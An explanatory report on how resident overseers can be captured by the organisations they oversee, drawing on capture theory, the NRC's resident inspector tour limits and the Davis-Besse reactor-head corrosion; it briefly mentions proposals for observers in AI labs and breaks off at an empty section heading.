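# Capture of resident overseers: nuclear inspectors, FAA designees and observers in AI labs

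## How an on-site overseer can come to side with the host

Resident oversight gives a regulator's employee a permanent desk inside the organisation he or she oversees, called the host. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and bank supervisors keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks. Some people now want similar observers inside companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence.

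An overseer on site learns things that a visitor does not, such as which pump keeps failing and whom to trust. She can reach the control room within minutes of an alarm and inspect equipment herself, while a colleague in a distant office would have to rely on the host's description. Firms know more about their own operations than regulators do, and *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a paper from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, says this imbalance makes extensive contact between the two staffs necessary in finance. The risk is that such contact leads the overseer to side with the host.

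A safety agency posts Ruth Pell, an invented inspector, to a chemical plant. In her second year, she notices that the plant is five weeks late testing a relief valve, which vents a vessel before it bursts. The rules require a written finding. It could understate the problem, or she might never write it, and this could happen in more than one way.

### What capture means

Regulatory capture means that an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. The idea owes most to the economist Stigler (1971), who was writing about whole industries. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce to gain subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler tested this in part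 on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farms owned many of them, where roads were good, and where the average railway haul was long, since trucks competed poorly over long distances. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railway station, but only half that for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

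Stigler was explaining laws and the interests behind them, and his theory leaves open what happens to a person like Pell. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more narrowly, as a consistent or repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the industry's that the industry intended and acted to bring about. A single lenient finding by Pell would not qualify, and neither would a hundred if she wrote them out of a friendship that nobody at the works had set out to cultivate. Under the wider definition, the hundred would count as capture because they serve the industry's interests, however she came to serve them. That definition therefore includes identification, the form of capture in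 which the overseer comes to see matters as the host does, without any bribe or promise.

### From first contact to the missing finding

Material interest is the traditional explanation. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists its channels: bribes, better-paid jobs in the industry, an agency's dependence on firms for its funds, and support for legislators who then pressure the agency. For Pell it might start with a lunch, and then a manager's remark that the company is always short of people with her background, with no mention of the valve. She already knows two former inspectors who earn more at the works than they did at the agency, and neither was known for making trouble. So she writes "late test, since corrected" where the rules call for a violation. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain that the prospect of a job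 is harder to police than a bribe because it needs no explicit agreement that a whistleblower could expose. Both sides know what to expect from past hiring and the customs of the industry.

An overseer can also side with the host without any such calculation, because she identifies with its staff. Kwak calls the wider phenomenon cultural capture and traces it to identity, status and relationships: a regulator more readily accepts a position from someone she sees as one of her own group, as her superior in wealth or learning, or as part of her social circle. Pell and the head of maintenance both trained as chemical engineers. They eat in the same canteen, and both want the works to run without an accident. By the second year she says "we" when she means the works. When the valve test turns out to be late, he explains that a supplier sent the wrong gasket. She knows this can happen to competent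 people, so she does not ring the supplier to check.

The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from psychology and economics experiments, which Kwak reviews. Participants in arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. Trainees in a Swiss military officers' programme trusted their own platoon more than other platoons, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. A field study of supermarket cashiers comes closer to a resident's situation. A cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but not when their shifts had little overlap with hers. Kwak infers that she cared what people thought of her if she was going to see them again. None of these participants was regulating anybody, so the studies make the mechanisms credible but don't show how strongly they affect an inspector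 with a legal duty.

Kwak offers an anecdote about regulators themselves. In 2010, staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, but turned out to work for the bank's regular supervisor, which typically keeps a group of employees on site. Kwak names neither the institution nor the supervisor. When readers asked how anyone could prove the theory, Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that it is difficult because every regulatory decision has several sufficient causes and data on regulators' social lives are hard to find.

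Interest and identification can also strengthen each other. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found that identification with the industry, sympathy for firms' problems in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness were empirically distinct among Australian nursing home inspectors. Hopes of a job in the industry predicted identification and sympathy, while the less tough inspectors tended to be former senior managers from the industry. An inspector who wants to join an industry may come to think well of it. Kwak offers a reason from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit their conduct. A regulator who believes that the industry's freedom is good for the public can favour the industry without discomfort.

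Even if Pell turned down the job and ate her lunch alone, she could still write a soft finding, because most of what she knows about the valve comes from the works. She asks for its test history. An engineer fetches the file, chooses which years it covers and explains the abbreviations. It shows eleven tests on time and one late, which he attributes to a clerical error. Another cabinet holds the file on an identical valve with a worse record, but she has no reason to ask for it. Her finding is an honest account of the papers she was given. Kwak argues that agency staff rely more on signals such as their trust in the speaker as issues become more complex and the agency has less capacity to work on them. Too much paper can have the same effect as too little. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar whom Kwak cites, calls it "information capture" when an agency is flooded with complex material that it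 must by law consider.

Pressure from an overseer's own superiors, by contrast, can stop her from reporting violations without changing her opinion of the host. Suppose Pell drafts a report of a clear violation. The director of the works calls her regional office and mentions the company's lawyers. Her supervisor returns the draft and asks for more evidence, then does the same with the next version. She drops the matter, and the following year she does not start a draft. Carpenter and Moss point to theoretical models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but gives in to the threat of political or legal retaliation. Money can also produce leniency from the top down. Kwak writes that the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former federal regulator of savings institutions, apparently courted fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation. Rotation, the compulsory replacement of an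 overseer after a set tour, would do little to help Pell because her successor would report to the same supervisor.

### When closeness helps

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that a regulator would lose information if it kept its inspectors cold and distant to avoid all this. When Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, he many times saw a safety director or a director of nursing take the inspector aside, describe a danger that head office would not pay to fix, and show where the files were. According to the book, inspectors who arrive as friendly persuaders get information they can later use to be tough, while those who arrive as tough enforcers get little.

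Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, put the argument in the form of a game. In each round the firm obeys the law or evades it, and the agency cooperates or punishes. A player who exploits a cooperative partner gets *T*, and the exploited partner gets *S*. Mutual cooperation pays each side *R* and mutual hostility pays *P*, where *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In a single round each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and both end up with *P*. If the game repeats, both can stay at *R* by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. This holds only if the players care enough about the next round. Its weight relative to the present one, δ, must exceed both

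(*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

The discount factor δ depends partly on the perceived probability of another round. That probability is high for a resident who returns to the same site every day, and rotation lowers it.

Capture enters the game as a weight α that the agency puts on the firm's payoff, with 1 − α left for its own. If both sides face the same payoffs, the agency's gain from punishing an obedient firm is α(*S* − *R*) + (1 − α)(*T* − *R*), and its gain from punishing a cheat is α(*P* − *T*) + (1 − α)(*P* − *S*). Both gains shrink as α grows. Let *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* be 4, 3, 2 and 0, numbers chosen only for illustration:

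| Weight on the firm's payoff (α) | Gain from punishing an obedient firm | Gain from punishing a cheat | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Punishes both |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 | Punishes only the cheat |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 | Punishes neither |

In this model, some sympathy for the firm therefore makes the agency a better regulator, but too much makes it useless. With other payoffs, there can be no level of sympathy that helps, and an agency can't use the model to tell how sympathetic a given inspector is. The model also assumes that the agency knows who has cheated, but an inspector who depends on the host's files may not know.

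Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of ninety-six Australian regulatory agencies by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite, which found that agencies were more cooperative and less inclined to prosecute where the same inspectors were in regular contact with the same companies. They acknowledge that this result can be read as productive cooperation or as capture, and that observers cannot easily tell which it is. Their remedy is to add a third party, a public interest group with access to everything the regulator knows, a seat at the negotiations, and the right to sue or prosecute if the regulator will not.

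### Telling capture from other failures

If cooperation and capture can look alike from outside, a short list of violations proves neither. Carpenter and Moss complain that people diagnose capture after almost any regulatory failure. Their best example is a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because such a body would come to take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it is a prediction by an interested party. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same volume, Carpenter adds that several generations of research have found correlations between agency decisions and industry wishes, but that few of these studies could rule out other explanations,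 such as an overlap between the industry's interest and the public's.

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry, and show that the industry, acting with intent, plausibly caused a good part of the shift. They accept that requiring intent will miss some real cases. The test is especially hard to meet when an overseer has come to identify with the host, because the host may have done nothing more than be friendly.

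The useful evidence about a single overseer is more ordinary. Suppose Pell's valve fails and investigators find no violation in her file. If she was overloaded, her schedule should show inspections she never reached, and she should have missed things the works would have been glad to hear as well as things it would have preferred to hide. If she did not understand what she saw, other inspectors with her training should miss the problem in the same records. If she lacked authority, her notes should describe the late test accurately, and the problem is a rule that gave her no power to act on it.

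Capture is the better explanation when the overseer knew of the lapse, had the time and power to act, and the finding was still weaker in the final report than in her notes. One such case could be an ordinary misjudgement, but several that all favour the host are harder to explain that way, especially if a visiting inspector judges the same facts more severely. The documents may then suggest how it happened: a job application, a string of returned drafts, or a technical argument she copied from the host's engineer without checking it.

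More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An overworked inspector relies more on what the host tells her, so proof that Pell was overworked would not show whether she had also come to depend on the works for her judgement. Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off with regulation than without it. A resident who occasionally softens a finding may still be worth having at the plant.

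### The outsider who is won over and the insider with public powers

Pell is an outsider. The agency hired her, pays her and can move her, and the worry is that she will lose the distance she had when she arrived. A regulator can also delegate some of its powers to someone who already works for the host. Ayres and Braithwaite favour delegating certain regulatory tasks to private parties, in some cases the regulated firms themselves, as long as the state keeps traditional regulation in reserve in case delegation fails. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises private persons called designees, often employees of the manufacturer, to make findings on its behalf.

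Suppose that the agency had no inspector at the chemical works and instead authorised the head of maintenance to certify valve tests in its name. He would identify with the works from the first day. He may be honest and know the valves better than Pell ever could, but the works sets his salary and decides on his promotion, and he reports to the managers who want the vessel back in service. Rotating him out makes little sense, because the agency would lose the knowledge it chose him for, and his replacement would be another employee of the works. The public's protection depends on whether he can write an adverse finding without being penalised, and whether someone at the agency has the time and skill to check the findings he signs.

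## The NRC's resident inspectors and the limit on their stay

The NRC has stationed outsiders like Pell at nuclear power plants since 1978. Their host is the licensee, the company that holds the plant's NRC licence. Congress and the agency worried early on that these inspectors would lose their independence through daily contact with the licensee. The agency's most visible response has been to limit the tour, the time an inspector is assigned to one site. The limit was three years at first and is now ten.

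### From visiting inspectors to residents

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors worked from regional offices and travelled to the plants. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in November 1983 that these inspectors had spent only about a quarter of their time at plant sites (*NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*). Preparation, travel and writing up took the rest. Even at the plant, they spent much of their time reading records instead of observing work or taking their own measurements.

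A trial of inspectors based near the plants ran from June 1974 to October 1976. Callan, then the NRC's executive director for operations, writes in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) that the staff thought the idea workable because it made better use of an inspector's time. In April 1977 the staff compared five arrangements: visits from the regional office, inspectors living near the sites, full-time inspectors on site, round-the-clock inspectors on site, and round-the-clock inspectors in the control room. They recommended full-time inspectors on site, an option that compared well on competence, usefulness, flexibility, objectivity and the effect on the licensee's motivation.

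The commissioners approved the plan that June, and the first 20 inspectors moved to their plants in the summer of 1978. By the end of 1982 the NRC had residents at 82 sites, and annual funding had risen from about $2.7 million to $11.4 million. The programme is smaller today. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a staff comparison with other agencies, counts 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations, about 4 percent of the agency's employees.

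In 1980 Congress asked for a report on the programme. It worried that one person might not know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, and that frequent contact with the licensee's staff might erode that person's objectivity. According to Callan, the NRC addressed the second worry by choosing mature, experienced inspectors, strengthening the code of conduct, keeping residents in frequent touch with their regional supervisors and limiting tours to three years. It also planned to have at least two residents at every operating site, but lacked the money to do this everywhere.

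### What a resident does in a week

The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the chapter of its inspection manual that governs operating plants, sets staffing at two resident inspectors for a site with one or two reactors and three for a site with three. Typically one of them is the senior resident. At least one resident, or a qualified substitute from the regional office, should be at the plant every working day.

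Most of a resident inspector's job is watching the plant and the people who run it. Under the NRC inspection tasks that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, inspectors were to observe the control room daily to verify that the plant stayed within its operating limits. They were also to watch routine maintenance for problems such as the wrong lubricant or an unqualified part, and to look inside panels for unauthorised jumpers, wires that bypass part of a circuit. Today's residents also work through a set of inspection procedures, each with a minimum number of samples, which they choose by risk instead of at random. They talk to their manager in the regional office several times a week and brief the specialists who come to inspect fire protection or radiation safety. If something goes wrong at the plant, they are usually the first NRC staff to evaluate it.

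Some of this inspection happens at night or at weekends, so the NRC can see whether the licensee's staff keep to the same standards when the managers have gone home. Each site should get at least 50 hours of it a year, at times the licensee cannot predict. The residents also have to live in the community around the plant, as Hanson (2025) notes in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*.

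A resident has a good deal of discretion. She decides which pump to look at this month and makes the first judgement on whether a lapse is more than minor. Inspection reports generally contain only findings above that threshold. Residents pass smaller problems to the licensee to correct and, outside a half-yearly review of trends, may not keep track of them. An inspector who had grown sympathetic to the plant could therefore be lenient in both decisions without breaking a rule.

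### How the NRC defines and checks objectivity

The NRC's manual chapter *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, last revised in March 2025, defines an objective inspector as one who carries out the agency's programmes and conducts her relationships "free from both partiality and antagonism" toward the licensee and its employees. A predecessor that GAO reprinted uses almost the same words. The definition covers patterns of conduct, so an inspector may like the people at the plant, and one lenient finding does not amount to a loss of objectivity.

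The older chapter listed detailed signs of lost objectivity for supervisors to look for. One was relying on what the licensee said and doing little to verify it. Another was language that was hostile to the licensee or defensive on its behalf, although supervisors were to treat words such as "we" and "my" as trivial. By these criteria, Pell would not have been faulted for saying "we" when she meant the works, but her failure to ring the supplier about the gasket would have counted against her. Supervisors were also to distinguish lost objectivity from weak job performance, a distinction that matters in the case of Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a reactor corroded badly with NRC inspectors on site.

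One criterion was that the number and severity of the violations an inspector reported should not change without explanation while the licensee's performance appeared unchanged. This check could reveal that an inspector was gradually becoming more lenient, but not that he had been lenient since his first week. A supervisor who judges the plant's performance largely from the inspector's reports may also see no discrepancy.

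Other criteria in the chapter are harder to defend as tests of objectivity. An inspector did well if he generally agreed with regional managers about the significance of an event and supported their final decisions. A resident who gave in when her supervisor kept returning her drafts would pass, while one who held out might not. An inspector also did well if nobody mentioned his objectivity at the periodic reviews of a licensee's performance.

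Inspectors still sometimes suspect their supervisors of suppressing findings. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, reported on a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed apparent violations found by inspectors. It did not substantiate the complaint and found instances in which the supervisor had later agreed with an inspector's position or acted on it. The NRC had issued one disputed violation as an "observation", a milder category that leaves the licensee to resolve the issue. The licensee had not done so when the investigation closed, though the investigators identified no safety concern.

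Under the current chapter, a line manager should observe each inspector at work at least once a calendar year and must record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. The manager considers whether the inspector verifies information independently, interprets facts without bias and describes the plant accurately. Managers should also tour the plant themselves and compare what they see with what the inspector has told them. The tour is probably the most useful of these checks because it gives the manager some evidence that did not come from the inspector.

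### Meals, friendships and a week somewhere else

The conduct rules that GAO reprinted were strict about hospitality. An inspector could accept a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection, if this was cheap and infrequent. He could not go out to eat with the licensee's staff, or go to a place of entertainment with them even at his own expense. The NRC suspended one inspector, a regional inspector and not a resident, for 30 days without pay for taking free tickets from a utility employee, and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant.

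The rules on personal relationships left more to the inspector's judgement. They forbade him to become "overly friendly" where this would look like a conflict of interest, but let him keep existing friendships and normal social activities. He had to act only if a friendship created a real or apparent conflict. If he could not avoid breaking one of the rules, he was to explain the facts in a memorandum to his supervisor. Disclosure therefore depended on his recognising the problem, which is hard for someone who has come to identify with the licensee.

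The same rules barred inspectors from owning shares in licensees, and from seeking or negotiating a job with a licensee while representing the NRC to it. The ban on shares is still in force and is comparatively easy to check. In its previous half-yearly report, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) described 11 employees who had reported owning prohibited securities. In the cases it had completed, it found no evidence that the employees had taken a substantial part in matters involving those companies. A ban on negotiating does less to prevent inspectors from being influenced by the prospect of a job that no one has mentioned.

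Each resident must also spend at least one week a year inspecting at another site. Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of such temporary assignments. One said that some inspections, such as those for cleanliness, are subjective, and that an inspector who has seen other plants can better judge whether a plant is clean enough. The week away does not, however, remove any wish a resident has to protect her own plant.

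A second resident offers a more continuous check, since he sees the same equipment and hears the same explanations. He may notice that his colleague has stopped asking questions. But he also deals with the same licensee every day, and if the two share an office and the same friends at the plant, both may gradually lose their independence. At some facilities outside the power reactor programme, which nominally have only one resident, the NRC (2026) allows up to ten consecutive working days without any inspector on site.

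### Asking the licensee about its inspector

Managers also collect the licensee's opinion. When visiting a plant, regional administrators, who run the NRC's regional offices, and the division directors below them should openly ask their counterparts there for feedback on how the NRC is carrying out its programme. Line managers should find out whether findings, or the way inspectors communicated them, have caused significant conflicts. The NRC also wants licensees to know that they can take a complaint about the regional administrator higher.

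Asking plant managers about the NRC's work mostly encourages leniency. A plant manager has good reason to report an inspector who is rude or makes a fuss over trivial lapses, but almost no reason to report one who overlooks a late test. The feedback is therefore better at revealing antagonism than partiality, although the NRC's definition of objectivity treats both as faults. Even without a complaint, a resident who knows that her superiors will soon ask the plant manager about the NRC's work may hesitate to report an unwelcome finding.

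The NRC still has reasons to collect the plant's comments on its inspectors. People tell a bullying inspector less, and the safety directors who confided in the inspectors Braithwaite watched would not have confided in a bully. NRC managers must also check that an adverse comment is valid before they act on it, which gives a strict inspector some protection. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal for a third party would suggest also asking a public interest group whether the resident is too soft. Under the procedure, regional administrators should look for chances to meet the public, but they have no duty to ask such a group for its view.

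Industry can influence senior managers without involving a resident, and a limit on residents' tours does not prevent this. The Inspector General investigated a private meeting in August 2019 at which industry representatives asked NRC managers to halt a series of experiments on high-energy electrical faults, a fire hazard in power plants. An NRC manager ordered the halt the same day, saying that the test procedures were inadequate. The agency later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, which duplicated about $377,000 in costs.

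### Three years, five, none, and five again

The NRC lengthened the three-year tour to five in 1981. Callan attributes the change to high inflation and mortgage rates, moving expenses that the government did not fully reimburse, and high turnover among the first residents. The agency raised residents' pay at the same time. GAO instead reports that the NRC had concluded that objectivity had not been a problem and that having two or more residents at many sites would reduce the risk. Both accounts may be right, since the cost of moving gave the agency a reason to relax the rule and the clean record made it less worried about doing so.

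By late 1983 the NRC had not compelled any resident to relocate under the limit, because it feared that many would resign. It estimated that a move would cost a resident $7,700 on average beyond what the government paid. It had asked Congress for authority to pay more, but Congress had asked for a study instead.

GAO advised the NRC to stop requiring inspectors to relocate, arguing first that experienced people would leave. When the agency began ordering regional inspectors to move to plants, annual attrition among its operating-reactor inspectors rose from 3.5 percent to 17 percent. Four former inspectors told GAO they had left to avoid relocating. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training.

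The second argument concerned what inspectors learn on site. Plants differ in design and utilities differ in their procedures, and most of the residents GAO interviewed had needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a new plant. Under a five-year limit, an inspector would be less than fully effective for between a fifth and two-fifths of the tour. Some residents said that after a couple of years they saw patterns in deficiencies that had at first seemed isolated, and that these patterns led them to deeper problems. A short tour would therefore remove inspectors at about the time they had become hardest to mislead.

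GAO also pointed to Canada, where the regulator had kept two residents at each nuclear plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move. The regulator said it had identified no potential cases of lost objectivity. In place of a fixed limit, GAO recommended that the NRC encourage relocation, keep the power to order it in individual cases, and make more use of measures some regional offices had already tried. These included giving a resident a new supervisor every three years, visiting the plant monthly instead of quarterly, and sending the resident to another plant for about two weeks.

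The evidence behind the advice is weak in places, as GAO partly acknowledged. The NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, but it had limited means of testing objectivity, and the Canadian record likewise consists of what a regulator noticed about its own staff. GAO did not choose its interviewees at random, and the serving residents among them stood to lose money under the policy they were discussing. There was fairly good evidence that the NRC lost experienced people because of rotation but much less about how quickly residents lose their independence, and the best tour length would depend on both.

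The commissioners accepted the recommendation and in January 1984 decided against a fixed tour length. Each resident's stay would depend on the agency's needs and on the resident's job performance and continued objectivity. Four years later the NRC's managers again set five years as the desired maximum. Callan says the reversal was meant to preserve objectivity, give each plant a fresh look, and supply the regional offices and headquarters with experienced inspectors. He mentions no inspector whose conduct prompted the change.

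### Why many residents left before the limit

In 1997 the commissioners asked their staff how to balance objectivity against experience. The staff replied, in a paper signed by Callan, that the five-year policy appeared to have helped maintain objectivity, but they gave no measurement of it, such as a comparison of findings by inspectors early and late in their tours. They did report that in November 1997 residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13 years, down from 1.79 and 2.33 three and a half years earlier.

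These figures cover inspectors who were still serving, so they don't measure completed tours. If every inspector stayed exactly five years and arrivals were evenly spread, the average time in post on any given day would be 2.5 years. The senior residents' average was not far below that. The junior residents' average was little more than half of it, so most of them must have been leaving well before the limit or had only just replaced someone who did.

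Departures were rising as well. In fiscal 1994, 19 inspectors left the resident programme, or 11.0 percent. In fiscal 1997, 39 left, or 22.3 percent. Of those 39, 17 left the NRC altogether, only one of them to retire, and 22 moved to other jobs in the agency. A rough calculation indicates how few people a limit can affect at such rates. It assumes that the same share leaves every year, whatever their length of service, and it ignores moves from one plant to another:

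| Years of service | Share still in the programme if 11.0% leave each year | Share still in the programme if 22.3% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 47% |
| 5 | 56% | 28% |
| 7 | 44% | 17% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% |

The limit's true effect was somewhat larger than this implies, because some inspectors who moved to other NRC jobs may have done so when their tours ran out. Even so, a limit of five years or more mainly affects a minority who want to stay. That minority probably includes some of the best inspectors, who know the plant thoroughly, and those most attached to the people there. The averages don't show which kind is more common.

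Callan reports that recent vacancy notices for resident inspectors had drawn essentially no applicants from within the agency, so the regions often hired people with no NRC experience, many of whom had worked at nuclear plants. Trainees often went to a site within six months of joining and completed their qualification there. A novice has to rely more on the licensee's explanations, and a recruit from the industry may already share its outlook. If compulsory moves drive experienced inspectors out, the agency loses some of the independence it gains from rotation when it replaces them with such recruits.

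### Seven years, for want of money

In August 1997 the commissioners approved a proposal to save $1.75 million by suspending the five-year policy for two years. The suspension would also serve as a pilot that might show whether longer tours were appropriate. The staff planned to phase in a seven-year limit case by case from fiscal 1998.

In August 1998, without waiting for the pilot's results, the commissioners set a seven-year maximum for new assignments and let current residents choose seven years instead of five (Hoyle, 1998, *Staff Requirements*). They cited "the realities of the budget situation" and wanted to return to five years for new tours if future budgets allowed. No inspector could yet have served the two additional years under the pilot, so it could not have provided evidence of their effect on objectivity. Seven years remained the general limit until 2025.

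### The inspector who came back

A limit on the length of a tour has little effect if an inspector can soon start another at the same place. In 2024 the NRC revised the chapter on operating plants to let managers assign a resident to the same facility for more than one tour, even with no other assignment in between. Managers were to consider factors including whether other qualified candidates were available and whether the facility's senior leaders had changed. The chapter on objectivity still stated the seven-year limit without qualification.

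A complaint soon tested the new rule. The complainant said that an inspector had completed a tour as a resident at one nuclear facility, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its licensee, and then accepted a resident post at a neighbouring facility run by the same licensee. The complainant argued that such continuous work with one company was incompatible with the NRC's standard of objectivity.

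The Inspector General did not substantiate the allegation. The NRC had revised its rule before it approved the assignment, and the inspector's managers had weighed the relevant factors and were permitted to decide in favour. The investigators did find that one of the intervening jobs had involved interactions with the licensee that could have looked like work on its affairs. They also found that the two chapters were inconsistent, and warned that this could weaken confidence in the agency's integrity and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. Although the case established that the managers had followed a policy, the published summary does not show whether the inspector treated the licensee differently on returning, because it does not compare his or her findings with anyone else's.

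In response, the NRC removed the seven-year limit from the chapter on objectivity and left the matter to the chapter on operating plants, where the rule on returning is now tighter than in 2024. Before returning to a facility, an inspector must have spent at least four years in other assignments. The regional administrator must also give the reasons for the return in writing, after considering factors such as changes among the licensee's senior managers. Those changes are relevant if the worry is attachment to particular people, because an inspector whose old acquaintances have left is more like a newcomer. A move to a neighbouring facility run by a different licensee counts as an entirely new assignment. But as worded, the rule applies to returns to a facility, so an inspector could move to a distant plant owned by the same company without falling under it.

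### Ten years

In September 2025 the commissioners extended the limit from seven years to ten, citing continued difficulty in filling resident posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Commissioner Hanson had argued in his vote that having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled. The agency was short of people more generally. At a briefing in 2025, NRC officials put attrition for the year at about 10.8 percent and described a hiring freeze with few exceptions.

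The commissioners also opened the job to people with backgrounds in the physical sciences as well as engineering. As standard practice, residents who finish a tour can now work from home full time for up to three years, so they need not move immediately. This eases the hardship of relocation, which GAO had cited as a drawback of compulsory moves, without extending their time at the plant.

The ten-year limit is in force under the version of the operating-plants chapter that the NRC issued on 3 June 2026, effective 1 July. Descriptions of the programme that give seven years are out of date. The limit applies to an inspector's total time at a site, including time before and after promotion from resident to senior resident. The director of the NRC's reactor regulation office must approve any longer stay, except for short extensions into the summer. Residents should normally stay at least four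 years before moving to another location.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's summary, the staff argued for the change on the grounds that the NRC had sufficient safeguards to detect any loss of objectivity that longer tours might cause. Those safeguards work only if a manager or a colleague notices a problem and acts, whereas a tour limit removes the inspector whether or not anyone has noticed one.

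*Benchmarking*, the NRC staff's comparison with other agencies, offers some support for longer tours. The Department of Energy has no tour limit for the representatives at its facilities, most of whom stay at one facility for their whole careers. The Department of Agriculture sets no limit for its more than 6,500 food inspectors, although most move to other posts after four years. The closest parallel is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has ten residents at five sites. In 2022 it abolished a loosely enforced guideline of three to five years because it judged that objectivity was not a concern compared with keeping the posts filled. The staff concluded that no other agency was concerned about objectivity.

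That finding is about the agencies' concerns. The comparison does not show that any of them had looked for lost objectivity and failed to find it, and the staff got part of their information from interviews with the agencies themselves. The Board was also explicit that it was making a trade-off. An agency that cannot fill a post may sensibly prefer an inspector who has been there too long to none, but that does not show that long stays are harmless.

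The commissioners asked their staff to assess later how the longer limit and related changes affect recruitment and retention. The NRC already tracks vacancies and resident demographics, and it offers departing residents an anonymous survey. These data could show whether the posts have become easier to fill. To learn whether residents become more lenient in their eighth or ninth year, the agency would have to compare their findings with those of visiting inspectors or newer residents at similar plants, but the commissioners did not ask for this comparison.

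### Fewer visitors

The NRC rated itself poorly on resident objectivity for 2025, the year it approved the longer limit. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the agency rated its reactor oversight red on three of 17 metrics, including "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". Aird does not define this metric, but its name suggests that it tracks whether residents gain experience away from their own plant, as in the compulsory week at another site.

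Aird attributes the rating to the government shutdown in the last quarter of 2025 and expects the metric to return to green in 2026. That explanation is plausible because residents keep working at their own plants during a shutdown, while much of the inspection work by visiting regional staff stops. If the metric does track work at other sites, a red rating means that some residents missed a chance to see another plant, and is not evidence that any of them had become partial. Aird also reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing during the year, though staffing was better than in previous years.

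The NRC made a more lasting change in March 2026, when it reduced its programme of routine inspections. Plants will keep at least two residents, but the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports that their presence should reduce the number of inspections by regional staff. The team that examines how a licensee finds and corrects its own problems will have two fewer members and visit only once every three years. Inspectors will work remotely where documents and interviews are sufficient, and the NRC expects to document fewer findings of very low safety significance.

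The NRC wants to concentrate on credible risks and spare well-run plants unnecessary work, and it may succeed. But visiting inspectors are among the few people who can judge the same equipment as a resident without depending on the same working relationships. With fewer visits, they will have fewer chances to notice that a resident has grown lenient. With fewer small findings on record, it will also be harder for a supervisor to tell whether an inspector is writing up less in her ninth year than in her second.

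## Davis-Besse: a corroded reactor with inspectors on site

Resident inspectors and visiting inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in northern Ohio missed severe damage to the reactor. In March 2002 the plant's staff found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident.

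### A hole in the reactor's lid

The reactor vessel holds the fuel in water under high pressure. Its lid, the vessel head, is carbon steel more than six inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, or nozzles, pass through the head, most of them for the rods that control the reaction. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons.

Water that leaks from a hot reactor usually flashes to steam and leaves dry white crystals of boric acid, which do little harm. If the acid stays wet, it can dissolve carbon steel quickly. Tests of nozzle leaks had measured corrosion rates of up to about four inches a year, but few people at the NRC knew about the tests. A red or brown deposit is a warning because the colour comes from rust.

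One of the nozzles on the reactor head at Davis-Besse had cracked along its length and was leaking. On 5 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, a repair crew was withdrawing its machining tool from the nozzle when the nozzle tipped sideways, although solid steel should have held it upright. FirstEnergy, the licensee, examined the area and found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the head. Only the lining, about three-sixteenths of an inch thick, had been holding back the reactor's water, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate, which had large uncertainties, was that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

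### What NRC staff saw before 2001

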